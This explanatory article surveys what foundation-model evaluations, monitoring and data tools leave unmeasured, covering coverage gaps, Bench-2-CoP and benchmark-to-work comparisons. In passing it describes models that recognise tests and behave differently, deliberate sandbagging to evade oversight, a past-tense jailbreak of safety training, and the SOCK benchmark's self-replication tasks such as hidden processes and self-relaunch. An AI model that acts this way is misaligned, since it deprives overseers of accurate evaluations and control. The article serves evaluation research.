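# What Evaluation, Monitoring and Data Tools for Foundation Models Fail to Measure

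## The three kinds of tool and the idea of a coverage gap

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses, either by its developer or by others. Language models such as GPT-5 are foundation models, as are many image and audio models. Developers build them in stages. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, many from the internet. During post-training, the developer refines it with smaller datasets and feedback on its outputs.

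The product is a trained network, but hardly anyone uses it by itself. People use a system, which is the model plus its instructions, tools, filters, interface and setting of use. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. An agent is a system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as a browser or a code editor, to finish a task.

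The difference matters because a harm can be present in one and absent from the other. A filter may block the threatening letters that a model readily writes, and a model that showed no problems in testing may do damage once somebody connects it to an email account.

### Tests, monitors and data tools

Developers, regulators and buyers judge foundation models with three kinds of tool. The most familiar is the evaluation, which is any systematic assessment of a model or system. Many evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (Longpre, Biderman and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical benchmark, SafetyBench. It has multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese in eight categories, including mental health and illegal activities, and its makers used it to test 25 models. Evaluations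 also include user studies and red-teaming, in which experts test a model by attacking it. An evaluation is called first-party if the model's own developer does it and third-party if anyone else does.

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and reviewing evidence about a system while people are using it. The simplest example is a filter on live conversations. An operator can run Meta's Llama Guard alongside a chatbot to flag harmful messages from either the user or the chatbot, then block or record the exchange. Another source of evidence is reports of incidents, which are events where an AI system caused or nearly caused harm.

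The remaining tools help people find and check training data. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research project, publishes a searchable catalogue of more than 1,800 text datasets for post-training. The catalogue records the provenance of each dataset, meaning where the data came from, who made it, and the licence under which others may use it.

These tools produce evidence at different points in a model's life, so one kind cannot replace another. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues connect this problem to the Collingridge dilemma in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024). The dilemma is that people understand a technology's safety best after it has come into wide use, when they have lost much of their power to shape it. Data checks happen early, when changes are easy but people can only guess at the harms, while monitoring happens after the model is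 in use and the harms are real.

### What counts as a coverage gap

A coverage gap is something that matters for a decision about a model but that the available tools measure barely or not at all. What counts as a gap therefore depends on the decision. If no existing test contains Portuguese medical notes, that is a gap for a Lisbon hospital that wants a model to summarise such notes, but not for a games studio buying the same model. Counting gaps also requires a taxonomy, which is a list of risks, tasks or skills to compare the tools against, and different lists will yield different gaps.

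Two other faults are easy to confuse with a coverage gap. In the first, a test covers a topic but has poor construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure well what its makers say it measures. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) describes a benchmark for harmful stereotyping that scored language models on pairs of associated words. Some of the pairs were harmless, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon", so the score was a poor guide to stereotyping even though the benchmark covered the topic. The second fault is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it is probably being tested. The test may cover the topic with excellent questions, but the model may behave differently outside the test.

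The other fault is that developers don't publish some sound results. As Bengio and colleagues point out, developers know what problems arose while they built a model and how it did on their internal evaluations. They keep much of this private, sometimes for defensible commercial reasons. A published result may be missing because no test exists, because the developer never ran it, or because the developer ran it and didn't release the result. A survey of published evaluations therefore describes fairly well what the public can check, but may understate what the companies know.

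The distinction matters because each problem needs a different remedy. A coverage gap requires a new test, a validity fault requires repairs to an existing one, and a silence requires the release of a document. Poor coverage and poor validity can be hard to tell apart in practice. A "bias" benchmark that covers only gender and occupation is either a bad measure of bias or a good measure of a small part of it. A reasonable way to settle such cases is to check what the makers claimed. If they claimed to measure bias in general, the test has a validity fault. If they claimed to cover only gender and occupation, the test may be fine, and the coverage gap is everything that nobody has tested.

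### The 2023 scheme: three layers and three gaps

Much of the current vocabulary comes from a 2023 paper by Weidinger, Rauh and eleven colleagues at Google DeepMind, who started from safety engineering. Engineers in industries that handled hazardous materials under tightly controlled conditions used to check each component for ways it could fail and treat the combined checks as a safety assessment of the whole system. This approach fails where people and software interact freely, because their interactions can cause an accident even when every component works as designed. Weidinger and colleagues argued that evaluators of generative AI were still checking components, and proposed three layers of evaluation, each of which adds context. Their examples show how one risk looks different at each layer.

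| Layer | Misinformation | Dangerous biological information |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the system and its parts, in isolation | How often does the system produce false statements? | Can the system output harmful biological information? |
| Human interaction: people using the system | Do users believe the false statements? | How likely are people to follow dangerous instructions by accident, and how hard is it to misuse the system on purpose? |
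| Systemic impact: society, the economy, the environment | Does trust in shared media suffer? | By what routes could a new biohazard spread? |

The layers are not ranked or sequential, and evaluators can work on all of them at once. A single layer can also include more than one kind of tool. The capability layer includes inspecting training data as well as benchmarks and red-teaming, while the human interaction layer includes watching how people use a released system.

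The paper then pooled every relevant evaluation known to its authors and reviewers by 10 October 2023. It included only evaluations whose publications described results from a generative AI system. It sorted them by layer, output medium and six areas of harm, and reported three gaps.

The coverage gap, as they called it, was a shortage of evaluations for whole areas of risk. The shortage was worst for information and safety harms (such as leaks of private data), harms to human autonomy, and socioeconomic and environmental harms. Coverage was incomplete even in an area with many evaluations. The collection held 83 evaluations of representation harms, in which a system misrepresents or demeans social groups. Sixty of them dealt with text alone, and 17% concerned binary gender and occupation. Several benchmarks for discrimination covered binary gender or skin colour but omitted age, religion,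 disability, nationality and class.

The context gap was the scarcity of evaluations at the human interaction and systemic layers; most of those collected were at the capability layer. The multimodal gap was the scarcity of evaluations for anything other than text. Three quarters of the evaluations targeted text output, four targeted audio, and none targeted video. The paper's numbered list attaches the explanations of the context and multimodal gaps to the wrong names, but the discussion after the list has them right. All three gaps are coverage gaps in the broader sense defined above, because each leaves something unmeasured due to the risk, context or medium involved.

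The paper does not treat its collection as complete, and the counts reflect what one group of people happened to know. The zero for video is partly due to the entry rule, because tests for harmful video existed but nobody had yet applied them to a generative system. The figures are also three years old, and companies have since turned video generation into an ordinary product. The paper's reasoning about gaps has held up better than its figures. Having many evaluations does not prove that an area is well covered, but having none does show that nobody who relies on published work can assess it.

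In their 2024 account of testing the Gemini models, Google DeepMind's researchers again reported that these gaps remained. They added that benchmarks are useful for only a limited time, because their questions may end up in the training data of later models. Coverage can therefore shrink even when no test is withdrawn. The researchers also recommended using records of real incidents to check and update the risk predictions that evaluators base their tests on.

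### The 2024 review of the wider toolbox

The DeepMind survey covered safety evaluations. Longpre and colleagues looked more widely, at the tools available to developers in every phase of the work, from choosing data to releasing a model. Their Cheatsheet collects more than 250 tools and resources for text, vision and speech. The team divided development into phases and assigned authors to phases or media according to expertise. Each author searched for software and other practical tools, literature that guides decisions, and frameworks such as risk taxonomies. They chose entries for their popularity on GitHub and Hugging Face, perceived usefulness, and quality of documentation. Sometimes they included a tool because too few people knew about it, as with several catalogues for less-resourced languages.

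The exercise produced four general findings. First, tools for data sourcing, evaluation and monitoring serve ethical and real-world needs poorly, because they often lack documentation, bear little resemblance to real use or misstate licences. Second, evaluations of safety, capabilities and environmental impact are opaque and hard to reproduce. One cited example is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had released models without the evaluation code and exact prompts behind the reported scores. Third, English text gets far more attention than other languages and media at every phase. Fourth, evaluators have mostly assessed models, but they need to assess whole systems.

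The last two findings closely match the multimodal and context gaps of 2023. This agreement is some evidence for those gaps, but weaker than agreement between independent researchers would be, since Weidinger and Rauh co-wrote both papers. The finding on reproducibility belongs mostly with the problem of unpublished results, which more tests would not solve.

The Cheatsheet openly acknowledges its limits. It samples resources up to March 2024, using criteria for inclusion that it calls "incomplete and subjective". It is meant for small and mid-sized developers and expects companies such as Google and OpenAI to follow stricter practices of their own, so it is weak evidence about what happens inside the largest laboratories. Its four findings are also the judgement of experienced people who had looked through a great many tools, and it does not count how many tools met each need.

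The finding on monitoring has an especially narrow basis. The pages on monitoring mainly cover watermarks in AI output, restricted access to models and reports of adverse events, while filters on live conversations appear in the chapter on evaluation. The finding is best treated as a well-informed claim that later, more systematic studies can test.

### The official position in 2026

Governments now attach consequences to these assessments. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models (roughly, foundation models) to keep technical documentation and a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most far-reaching dangers, must also evaluate them and report serious incidents. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice, with chapters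 on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, or meet its requirements another way. Enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August; the European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

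The *International AI Safety Report*, whose advisory panel includes nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, is the closest thing to an agreed scientific view of the tests themselves. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. They give three reasons for this.

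Many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they are meant to measure. Multiple-choice questions, for example, let a model reach the right answer by shortcuts, which inflates its score. Models with good scores can also behave badly in use. In one experiment, fine-tuning models to sound warm made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed similar to those of more reliable models. A medical study covering more than 300,000 real interactions found unsafe or ambiguous answers from models with strong benchmark results, though the report gives no rate for those answers. Testers also cannot foresee every way a system might fail. For example, researchers have got past safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

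The evaluation gap is therefore wider than the coverage gap. The problem with multiple-choice questions is validity. The past-tense trick exposes a true coverage gap, since the testers had not thought to try it. The warm-sounding models fall somewhere between these two cases, because the benchmarks may have measured exactly what they were built to measure, but nobody had included the behaviour that changed. Bengio and colleagues treat undisclosed results as a separate problem, under information asymmetries.

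The 2026 edition draws on evidence published before December 2025 and concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition also addressed bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, but the 2026 edition largely leaves these to other bodies. The DeepMind survey had found that environmental harm was among the areas with the fewest evaluations.

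## How researchers count what a set of tests covers

The DeepMind survey of 2023 found gaps in coverage by sorting evaluations into areas of harm and counting how many fell into each. Later studies use much the same method on a larger scale, often with a language model doing the sorting. The counts depend on choices the researchers made beforehand, so they are less exact than they look.

### From a taxonomy to a count

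Researchers first choose a taxonomy, and the right one depends on their question. A regulator's list of risks suits a study of legal compliance, and a list of occupations suits a study of how well agent benchmarks represent work. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by how aware people are of each risk and how well they understand it. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, needed a list of attacks on language models. They took 401 entries from 932 research papers, then added 106 that none of those papers mentioned, drawing on the wider security literature and their own reasoning about what an attacker might try. A taxonomy built only from the papers would have left out any attack that researchers and test makers had both overlooked.

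The researchers then choose which tests to examine, such as every public benchmark they can find or only those that developers cite in their reports. This choice limits what they can conclude, because a category with no questions in six benchmarks may have many in a seventh.

Researchers then assign each item to one or more categories. People can do this by hand for a few hundred questions, but for a hundred thousand, researchers usually use a language-model judge. They write a prompt that defines each category and gives a few worked examples, feed the model one question at a time, and collect its labels in a fixed format. One hazard is forced assignment, where an item is given a category even though none fits. *Taxonomy-Aligned Risk Extraction from 10-K Filings with Autonomous Improvement Using LLMs* (2026) describes this problem in a system that matched every risk from companies' annual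 reports to the most similar category. Allowing a judge to answer "none" reduces this problem, although the judge can still apply a category too broadly.

To check the judge, experts label a sample themselves and compare. Simple agreement is a poor yardstick for rare categories. If 1% of questions concern weapons, a judge that never uses the "weapons" label will agree with the experts 99% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa:

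κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each party uses the label. The useless weapons judge has a kappa of 0, and a perfect judge has a kappa of 1.

How accurate the labels appear also depends on how they are checked. In the attack study, human reviewers accepted 92% of 200 sampled labels from the judge. When a second language model classified the same 200 attacks from scratch, it chose the same cell of the final grid as the judge for only 80.5% of them. The human annotators agreed with each other on the cell 86.1% of the time, so some of the disagreement probably comes from the categories.

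### Breadth and concentration

The simplest measure of coverage is breadth:

breadth = categories with at least one item / all categories

Breadth takes no account of how the items are spread. A second measure, the effective number of categories, does. Let s₁ be the first category's share of all the labels, s₂ the second's, and so on. Then:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

The effective number is n if the items are spread evenly over n categories, and 1 if they are all in one category. Ecologists use the same formula to measure the diversity of species in a habitat.

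Suppose a developer has 1,000 questions and a list of ten risks. One risk has 930 questions, seven have 10 each, and two have none. Breadth is 8/10, or 80%. The first risk's share of the questions is 0.93 and each of the seven has a share of 0.01, so the sum of squares is 0.8649 + 0.0007 = 0.8656. The effective number is the inverse of that sum, about 1.2. The developer can truthfully report 80% coverage even though the set is hardly more varied than a test of a single risk.

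A higher effective number isn't always better, because a serious risk may deserve most of the questions. Neither formula gives the number of questions a category needs.

Both measures also change with the size of the categories. Iyer and colleagues arranged their attacks in a grid of 24 cells, one for each combination of four attacker aims and six kinds of defence to get past. The three main benchmarks they audited reach at most six cells, or 25%, but those six cells hold 409 of the 507 entries in the taxonomy, or 81%. The 25% figure gives a cell with one kind of attack the same weight as a cell with 125. The 81% figure is too high because it counts 364 entries as covered by HarmBench, one of the three benchmarks, which uses only 18 attack methods.

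### Bench-2-CoP: six benchmarks against the EU Code

The best-known count of this kind concerns the EU's Code of Practice. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, asked how much of the Code's list of dangerous model characteristics the usual benchmarks cover. They read the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies reported, and selected five:

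- MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects (115,700 items in their copy)
- BBQ, questions that probe for social stereotypes (58,492)
- CommonsenseQA, everyday reasoning (10,962)
- BIG-Bench Hard, puzzles that earlier models found difficult (6,511)
- TruthfulQA, questions that invite popular falsehoods (790)

They added Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions by subject experts, to find out whether a newer set would do better. That made 194,955 questions.

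Their taxonomy had 22 categories. Thirteen were capabilities, or things a model can do, such as finding security holes in software. Nine were propensities, or things it tends to do, such as presenting false information as fact (hallucinating).

Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, with at least 30 from each benchmark, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The team then tried three language models as judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts (kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities), so the team used it to label the whole collection.

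| Capability or propensity | Questions | Largest contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | MMLU |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | BBQ |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | MMLU |
| Processing several media | 9,502 | MMLU |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 | BIG-Bench Hard |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | MMLU |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities | 17 | MMLU |
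| Operating autonomously | 5 | MMLU |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | – |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | – |
| Automated AI research and development | 0 | – |

Two propensities, colluding with other AI systems and failing to coordinate with them, also had no questions. By the measures above, breadth is 17/22, or 77%, and the effective number of categories is about 2.9.

The paper reports that, on average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concern hallucination and 31.2% concern reliability. Each figure is an average of six percentages, one for each benchmark, so TruthfulQA's 790 questions count as much as MMLU's 115,700. When all the questions are pooled, about 54% concern hallucination. Although the paper describes the figures as shares of relevant questions, 61.6% can be reproduced from its tables only by dividing by all of a benchmark's questions, relevant or not.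 Because a question can have several labels, the averages for all the categories add up to about 136%, so the share left for other categories can't be found by subtracting these two figures from 100%.

MMLU supplies 83% of the hallucination labels, because the judge counted wrong answers to factual questions as hallucinations. Prandi and colleagues concede that this confuses not knowing something with making it up. Without MMLU, bias replaces hallucination as the largest category, with 54,465 labels to 18,032. The effective number also falls to about 2.3, so the collection is concentrated with or without MMLU.

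Another result looks like a fault in the judge. It labelled 1,852 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of hallucination, and the same number as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. It's hard to see how three quarters of an academic exam could reveal a tendency to do harm. Prandi and colleagues attribute the result to the exam's forward-looking design, but the judge may simply have applied the two labels together. If so, the harmful-use category has almost no real questions.

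The sample checked against experts contained few examples of the rarer categories. If it resembled the full collection, it held roughly 50 capability labels, many of them for processing several media, and probably none for hacking or weapons. The kappa of 0.75 is therefore weak evidence that the judge would recognise a question about self-replication. The zeros are still believable, because these benchmarks consist of exams and puzzles, and a model cannot copy itself to another computer by answering a multiple-choice question.

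The study's last step, linking the categories to the Code's four systemic risks, is the least reliable. The Code doesn't specify which capabilities and propensities contribute to which risk, so the team's experts decided. They linked hallucination and bias to harmful manipulation, which gave that risk 88.2% coverage, compared with 0.4% for loss of control. But the capability that directly concerns manipulating people has only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the collection.

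### Do the zeros describe the whole field?

The six benchmarks consist mostly of questions and answers. Prandi and colleagues excluded coding benchmarks because they saw little direct connection to safety, but programming tasks are the natural way to test whether a model can automate AI research. They also left out SecureBio, a biosecurity test, although they found in their survey that OpenAI and Anthropic use it.

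They defend the selection by saying they deliberately focused on what developers most often disclose, and they acknowledge that outside organisations such as METR and Apollo do specialised, often confidential evaluations. Within that scope the result is useful, because it shows that a developer who sends a regulator only scores on these six benchmarks has sent no evidence about self-replication. But they also claim that the field lacks "any standardized method to detect the emergence" of the three missing capabilities, and a review of six benchmarks cannot establish that.

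The claim is weakest for automated AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) lists many tests of it, including MLAgentBench (2024), which has 13 machine-learning experiments. RE-Bench (2025) has seven research-engineering problems and compares agents with human experts under time limits. MLE-bench draws 75 tasks from the competition site Kaggle, although *1GC-7RC* (2026) notes that many of them test data handling more than model design. AIRS-Bench (2026), which *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) uses for its experiments, has 20 tasks from recent papers and gives agents no starting code. *ResearchGym* (2026) has five tasks with 39 sub-tasks.

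These tests still leave parts of the work unmeasured. *Singularity-Bench* (November 2026), a benchmark in which agents build AI agents, divides AI development into six layers. In its own comparison, it fully covers all six, while RE-Bench and two newer rivals do not. A benchmark's makers have an interest in such a result, but a category can still have gaps even when it has several tests.

Self-replication had fewer public tests. In *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) presented what they believed was the first standard benchmark for it, though they cited earlier experiments by other groups. SOCK gives an agent five tasks in a closed environment. In the easiest, the agent copies its own code into its working folder. In harder ones, it must leave a hidden process running, schedule its own relaunch, or copy itself into a neighbouring container, which is a walled-off environment on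 the same network. Eight models completed 26 of the 40 attempts. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the institute's own tests for self-replication and for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on an evaluation. Sandbagging is one way to evade oversight, so public bodies also have tests relevant to the zero for oversight evasion.

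The zeros for collusion and poor coordination in Bench-2-CoP are best read as a finding about the question sets that developers tended to cite in 2025. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) examined a larger collection of 40 benchmarks and found nine that mainly concern safety among several agents. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) sorts existing safety benchmarks under all four of the Code's systemic risks and grades models on them.

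### Did the final Code keep the categories?

The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025 after three drafts, according to the law firm Freshfields in *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The final text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists 14 capabilities and 10 propensities, two more categories than Bench-2-CoP used. All 22 of the study's categories survive in some form, so those with a count of zero still correspond to entries in the Code. The final text adds capabilities that could cause serious and persistent infringement of fundamental rights, and it splits misalignment into misalignment with human intent and with human values. Breadth would be between 17/24 and 19/24, or 71% to 79%, depending on whether the six benchmarks contain anything relevant to the additions.

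How an entry is worded can matter as much as whether it is included. In the final text, self-reasoning includes a model's ability to tell whether it is being evaluated. Bench-2-CoP found 11 questions on self-reasoning, all from TruthfulQA, which tests models on popular falsehoods and is unlikely to measure that ability.

The list of headline risks changed more. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, named five, including large-scale illegal discrimination. The final Code names four and omits discrimination. Bench-2-CoP therefore counts BBQ's questions towards harmful manipulation, although they would have counted towards discrimination under the second draft.

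The Code describes the capabilities and propensities as possible sources of risk that developers should consider. It does not require a benchmark question for each, so a count of zero is not a breach. It sets separate standards for evaluations, such as validity and reproducibility. Its third list covers 13 circumstances, such as access to tools, the number of users and the level of human oversight. Bench-2-CoP did not count these, so its figures leave out much of what Weidinger and colleagues called the context gap.

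### What a count cannot show

Every item adds one to a count, however little anyone learns from it. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, propose a formula for how well an item separates the leading models:

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the item's difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ peaks when the two are equal, so questions that are far too easy or too hard contribute little. The term z, which runs from 0 to 1, is how far developers or models have already seen the item or trained for it. A question that every leading model answers correctly has a weight near zero, but it still counts in full towards breadth. The formula suits rankings better than safety decisions, because a regulator would want to know if every model failed a test of weapon-making, even though that result doesn't separate the models.

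Whole benchmarks vary in quality too. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) scored 26 popular benchmarks on how likely they are to lead users to a wrong conclusion, and found that each had significant risk in at least one of five respects.

A category also counts towards breadth if only one item tests it. Adding only SOCK's easiest task, copying a file, would raise Bench-2-CoP's breadth from 17 categories to 18. The full suite is more demanding, but it leaves out how an agent would get the money and computing power to keep its copies running. Its overall score also measures something narrower than the ability to replicate. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed all five tasks and scored 7.58, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed two and scored 52.76, because the score rewards speed, stealth and economy. The nine benchmarks for safety among several agents are similarly limited because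 they all run in closed environments with restricted tools.

The most serious omissions are categories missing from the taxonomy itself, because a count cannot show a zero for a category that does not exist. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) recounts that the parties negotiating the Code disagreed about whether systemic risk should mean mainly extreme dangers or give equal weight to matters such as fundamental rights. The four risks in the final text mostly reflect the narrower view. The Code mentions environmental risks among the examples that developers should draw on when identifying systemic risks. But environmental harm is neither a capability nor a propensity, so Bench-2-CoP could not detect the shortage of environmental evaluations that the DeepMind survey had reported two years earlier.

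## Capability tests compared with real work and everyday requests

Bench-2-CoP counted how many benchmark questions covered each danger on a list. An employer who wants to know whether a model can do a job needs a list of the work people do instead. The US Department of Labor keeps one called O*NET, which breaks occupations down into tasks and activities. Researchers have begun to use O*NET to count the benchmarks that cover different kinds of work.

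### Agent benchmarks and the American labour market

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford (2026) made the largest such count in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* They compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with 1,016 US occupations. They included only benchmarks that put an agent in an interactive environment, such as a browser or a desktop, and had at least some tasks that resembled real work.

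The team sorted tasks by domain and by skill. The domain taxonomy has 23 job families, such as management or legal work, each divided into occupations. The skill taxonomy has 41 activities, such as getting information, that occur in many jobs. Using these taxonomies, GPT-5 labeled each task description with every domain and skill that applied. The team then compared the distribution of labels with government figures on employment and pay.

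The labels fall overwhelmingly in computing and mathematics, a job family with 7.6% of US employment by the study's figures. Benchmarks test very little of the other work that people do mainly on computers. Management is 88% digital but has 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Architecture and engineering is 71% digital and has 0.7%, and legal work is 70% digital and has 0.3%. The skills tested are mostly getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment once each job is weighted by how much the skill matters in it. Benchmarks hardly test dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

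Yet the same study reports that the benchmarks cover 56.5% of the domain taxonomy and 85.4% of the skill taxonomy, which matches 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 skills. Both figures measure breadth, so one matching task is enough for a job family or skill to count as covered. Legal work has roughly 58 of the 19,179 examples but adds as much to the 56.5% as computing does. (The 19,179 are probably labels, since the model mapped fewer tasks than that and a task can have several labels.) The coverage figures are therefore useful mainly for showing gaps. On this reading, ten job families had no matching task in any of the 43 benchmarks.

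GPT-5 labeled 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks. To save money, the team sampled each large benchmark in batches of five until new batches stopped adding much coverage. This preserves breadth but reduces the differences in size between benchmarks. WorkArena has 16,833 tasks and OfficeBench has 300, but each contributed 300. The percentages for management and law describe this sample. It may give a fairer picture than the full set, because many tasks in the largest benchmarks are near-copies of one another.

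The labels for rare domains also had little checking. In the main text, two people reviewed 90 mapped tasks and agreed with the model about 90% of the time. Legal tasks make up 0.3% of examples, so a sample of 90 would probably contain none. An appendix describes a bigger check of 20 tasks from each benchmark, with agreement of 92% for domains and 93% for skills. Even that would include only two or three legal tasks. Mislabelling could easily shift the legal figure from 0.3% to 0.6%, but it could hardly account for the dominance of programming in the collection.

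A label shows only that a task is related to a kind of work, and the task may be a much simplified version of that work. About 27% of the sampled tasks needed a single skill. Wang and colleagues therefore propose reporting results by complexity, measured by the number of distinct steps in a task. An agent's "autonomy level" is the highest complexity at which its success rate exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 80%. Outside computing, business and office work, most tasks had six steps or fewer, so the benchmarks barely show how agents would handle a long legal or managerial job. The autonomy level also ignores failures at lower complexity, although the team found that agents struggled to find information or coordinate with others, particularly on simpler tasks.

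### What people ask chatbots to do

Many people ask chatbots for help with small tasks that no job description mentions, so a benchmark whose tasks matched the labour market could still miss those requests.

Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, compared benchmarks with actual use. They used a survey of 18,000 Danish workers to identify the tasks where ChatGPT could save the most time, and grouped these tasks into six capabilities. A dataset from Anthropic matches more than four million prompts to O*NET tasks. Miller and Tang assigned each of the 100 most common tasks, which made up just over half of all use, to one or more of the six capabilities. They then looked for a widely used benchmark for each capability, first in developers' release notes and then in the wider literature.

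| Capability | Share of use within the top 100 tasks | Benchmarks that fit best |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | WebDev Arena |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | None |
| Generating text and ideas | 25.5% | Chatbot Arena's creative writing section, WritingBench |
| Retrieving information | 16.6% | SimpleQA |
| Summarising | 16.6% | FACTS Grounding, MRCR |
| Structuring data | 4.0% | None |

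Reviewing work includes checking an email for tone and clarity, and structuring data includes converting references from one citation style to another. None of the benchmarks for the other four capabilities directly measures how much time or effort the model saves its user, although that saving is a large part of why people ask for help.

The 58.9% for reviewing overstates the gap. A task can have several labels, and "modify existing software to correct errors" counts as both technical assistance and reviewing. Technical assistance (65.1%) and reviewing (58.9%) add up to 124%, so at least 24% of use, or about two fifths of all reviewing, must carry both labels. Coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench, in which agents repair faults in real software, already test some of that work. The untested remainder is other kinds of reviewing, such as commenting on an essay or a report, and the study gives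 no figure for it. Its usage data and list of benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier, so newer tests may have filled part of the gap.

These figures make the emphasis on programming look less strange than the occupation study did, because programming is a large part of what people typed into Claude, though a small part of employment. Neither measure is neutral. Miller and Tang cite a survey in which 88% of the employees who use AI at work are in non-technical jobs, and they suggest that developers each send more prompts. Counting prompts therefore gives heavy users more weight than counting people would. Usage also depends on what models can do well. If models edit contracts badly, lawyers will not ask them to, and few such requests will appear in the logs even if a test of contract editing is needed.

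### Why an average score misleads a buyer

Suppose system A gets 90% of coding tasks right and 50% of drafting tasks. System B gets 75% and 70%. A benchmark that weights the two kinds of task equally gives A 70% and B 72.5%, so B looks slightly better. What a buyer gets depends on the buyer's own mix of work:

expected accuracy = (share of task 1 × accuracy on task 1) + (share of task 2 × accuracy on task 2) + …

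| | Equal weights | 80% coding, 20% drafting | 20% coding, 80% drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 70% | 82% | 58% |
| System B | 72.5% | 74% | 71% |

A software firm that relied on the average would buy the wrong system. A public relations firm would buy the right one, but would not learn that system A was 13 points worse for its purposes. The two systems score equally when coding makes up about 57% of the work.

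The economist Joshua Gans has worked out when this error hurts. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, shows that a system does worse in use than on a benchmark exactly when the buyer's most common tasks are the ones that the system handles worst. For a benchmark that gives n categories equal weight, the gap can be written as:

error in use − error on the benchmark = n × Cov(task share, error rate)

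The covariance is positive when categories with larger shares tend to have higher error rates. For system A at the public relations firm, it is 0.06. Multiplying this by the number of categories, two, gives a gap of 0.12, the difference between 70% and 58%.

Gans also has an argument that the gap will tend to run against the buyer. An earlier version of the paper, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), represents tasks as positions along a line. The system knows some points on the line and has to guess between them, and its average error in a gap grows with the length of the gap. A benchmark that samples every gap equally gives short and long gaps the same weight. Users land in long gaps more often, because long gaps take up more of the line. With one gap of length 1 and another of length 3, the benchmark's average gap is 2. A user lands in the longer one three times out of four,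 so the average gap a user meets is (1 × 1 + 3 × 3) / 4 = 2.5. In general:

error in use / error on the benchmark = 1 + CV²

CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. If the known points are scattered at random, CV is 1 and users encounter twice the benchmark error.

That doubling follows from the picture, not from measurements of any product. It assumes that a system is weakest on the tasks where people spend most of their time. But developers have good reason to train hardest on common requests, which would tend to make systems stronger on them. The covariance formula doesn't rely on this assumption, and a buyer can apply it to real scores.

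An average score can also hide how useful a system is for particular tasks. A buyer who knows where a system fails can leave those tasks to people. The public relations firm could use system A only for coding, which is a fifth of its work, and get 90% accuracy there. But Gans points out that users who delegate only the tasks they already trust a system to do will never find out that a new version has improved at the others.

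As a remedy, he proposes that providers publish scores by task category, so that each organisation can apply its own weights. A hospital and a bank, for instance, could weight MMLU's subjects differently. This takes little effort and would help immediately, though accuracy scores would still count a misplaced comma and a misread dosage as equal errors. Reweighting also can't produce a score for a category the benchmark doesn't score, such as legal drafting.

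### Tests built from real jobs

Several benchmarks try to fill in the missing categories by basing their tasks on real work. The best known is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Its tasks come from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Experts compare the model's document or spreadsheet with one a professional made for the same task and say which is better. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation.

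Choosing tasks this way broadens coverage. By Wang and colleagues' count, GDPval's 220 public tasks cover 11 of the 23 job families and 24 of the 41 skills, more skills than any of the other 42 benchmarks. SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks but covers three job families.

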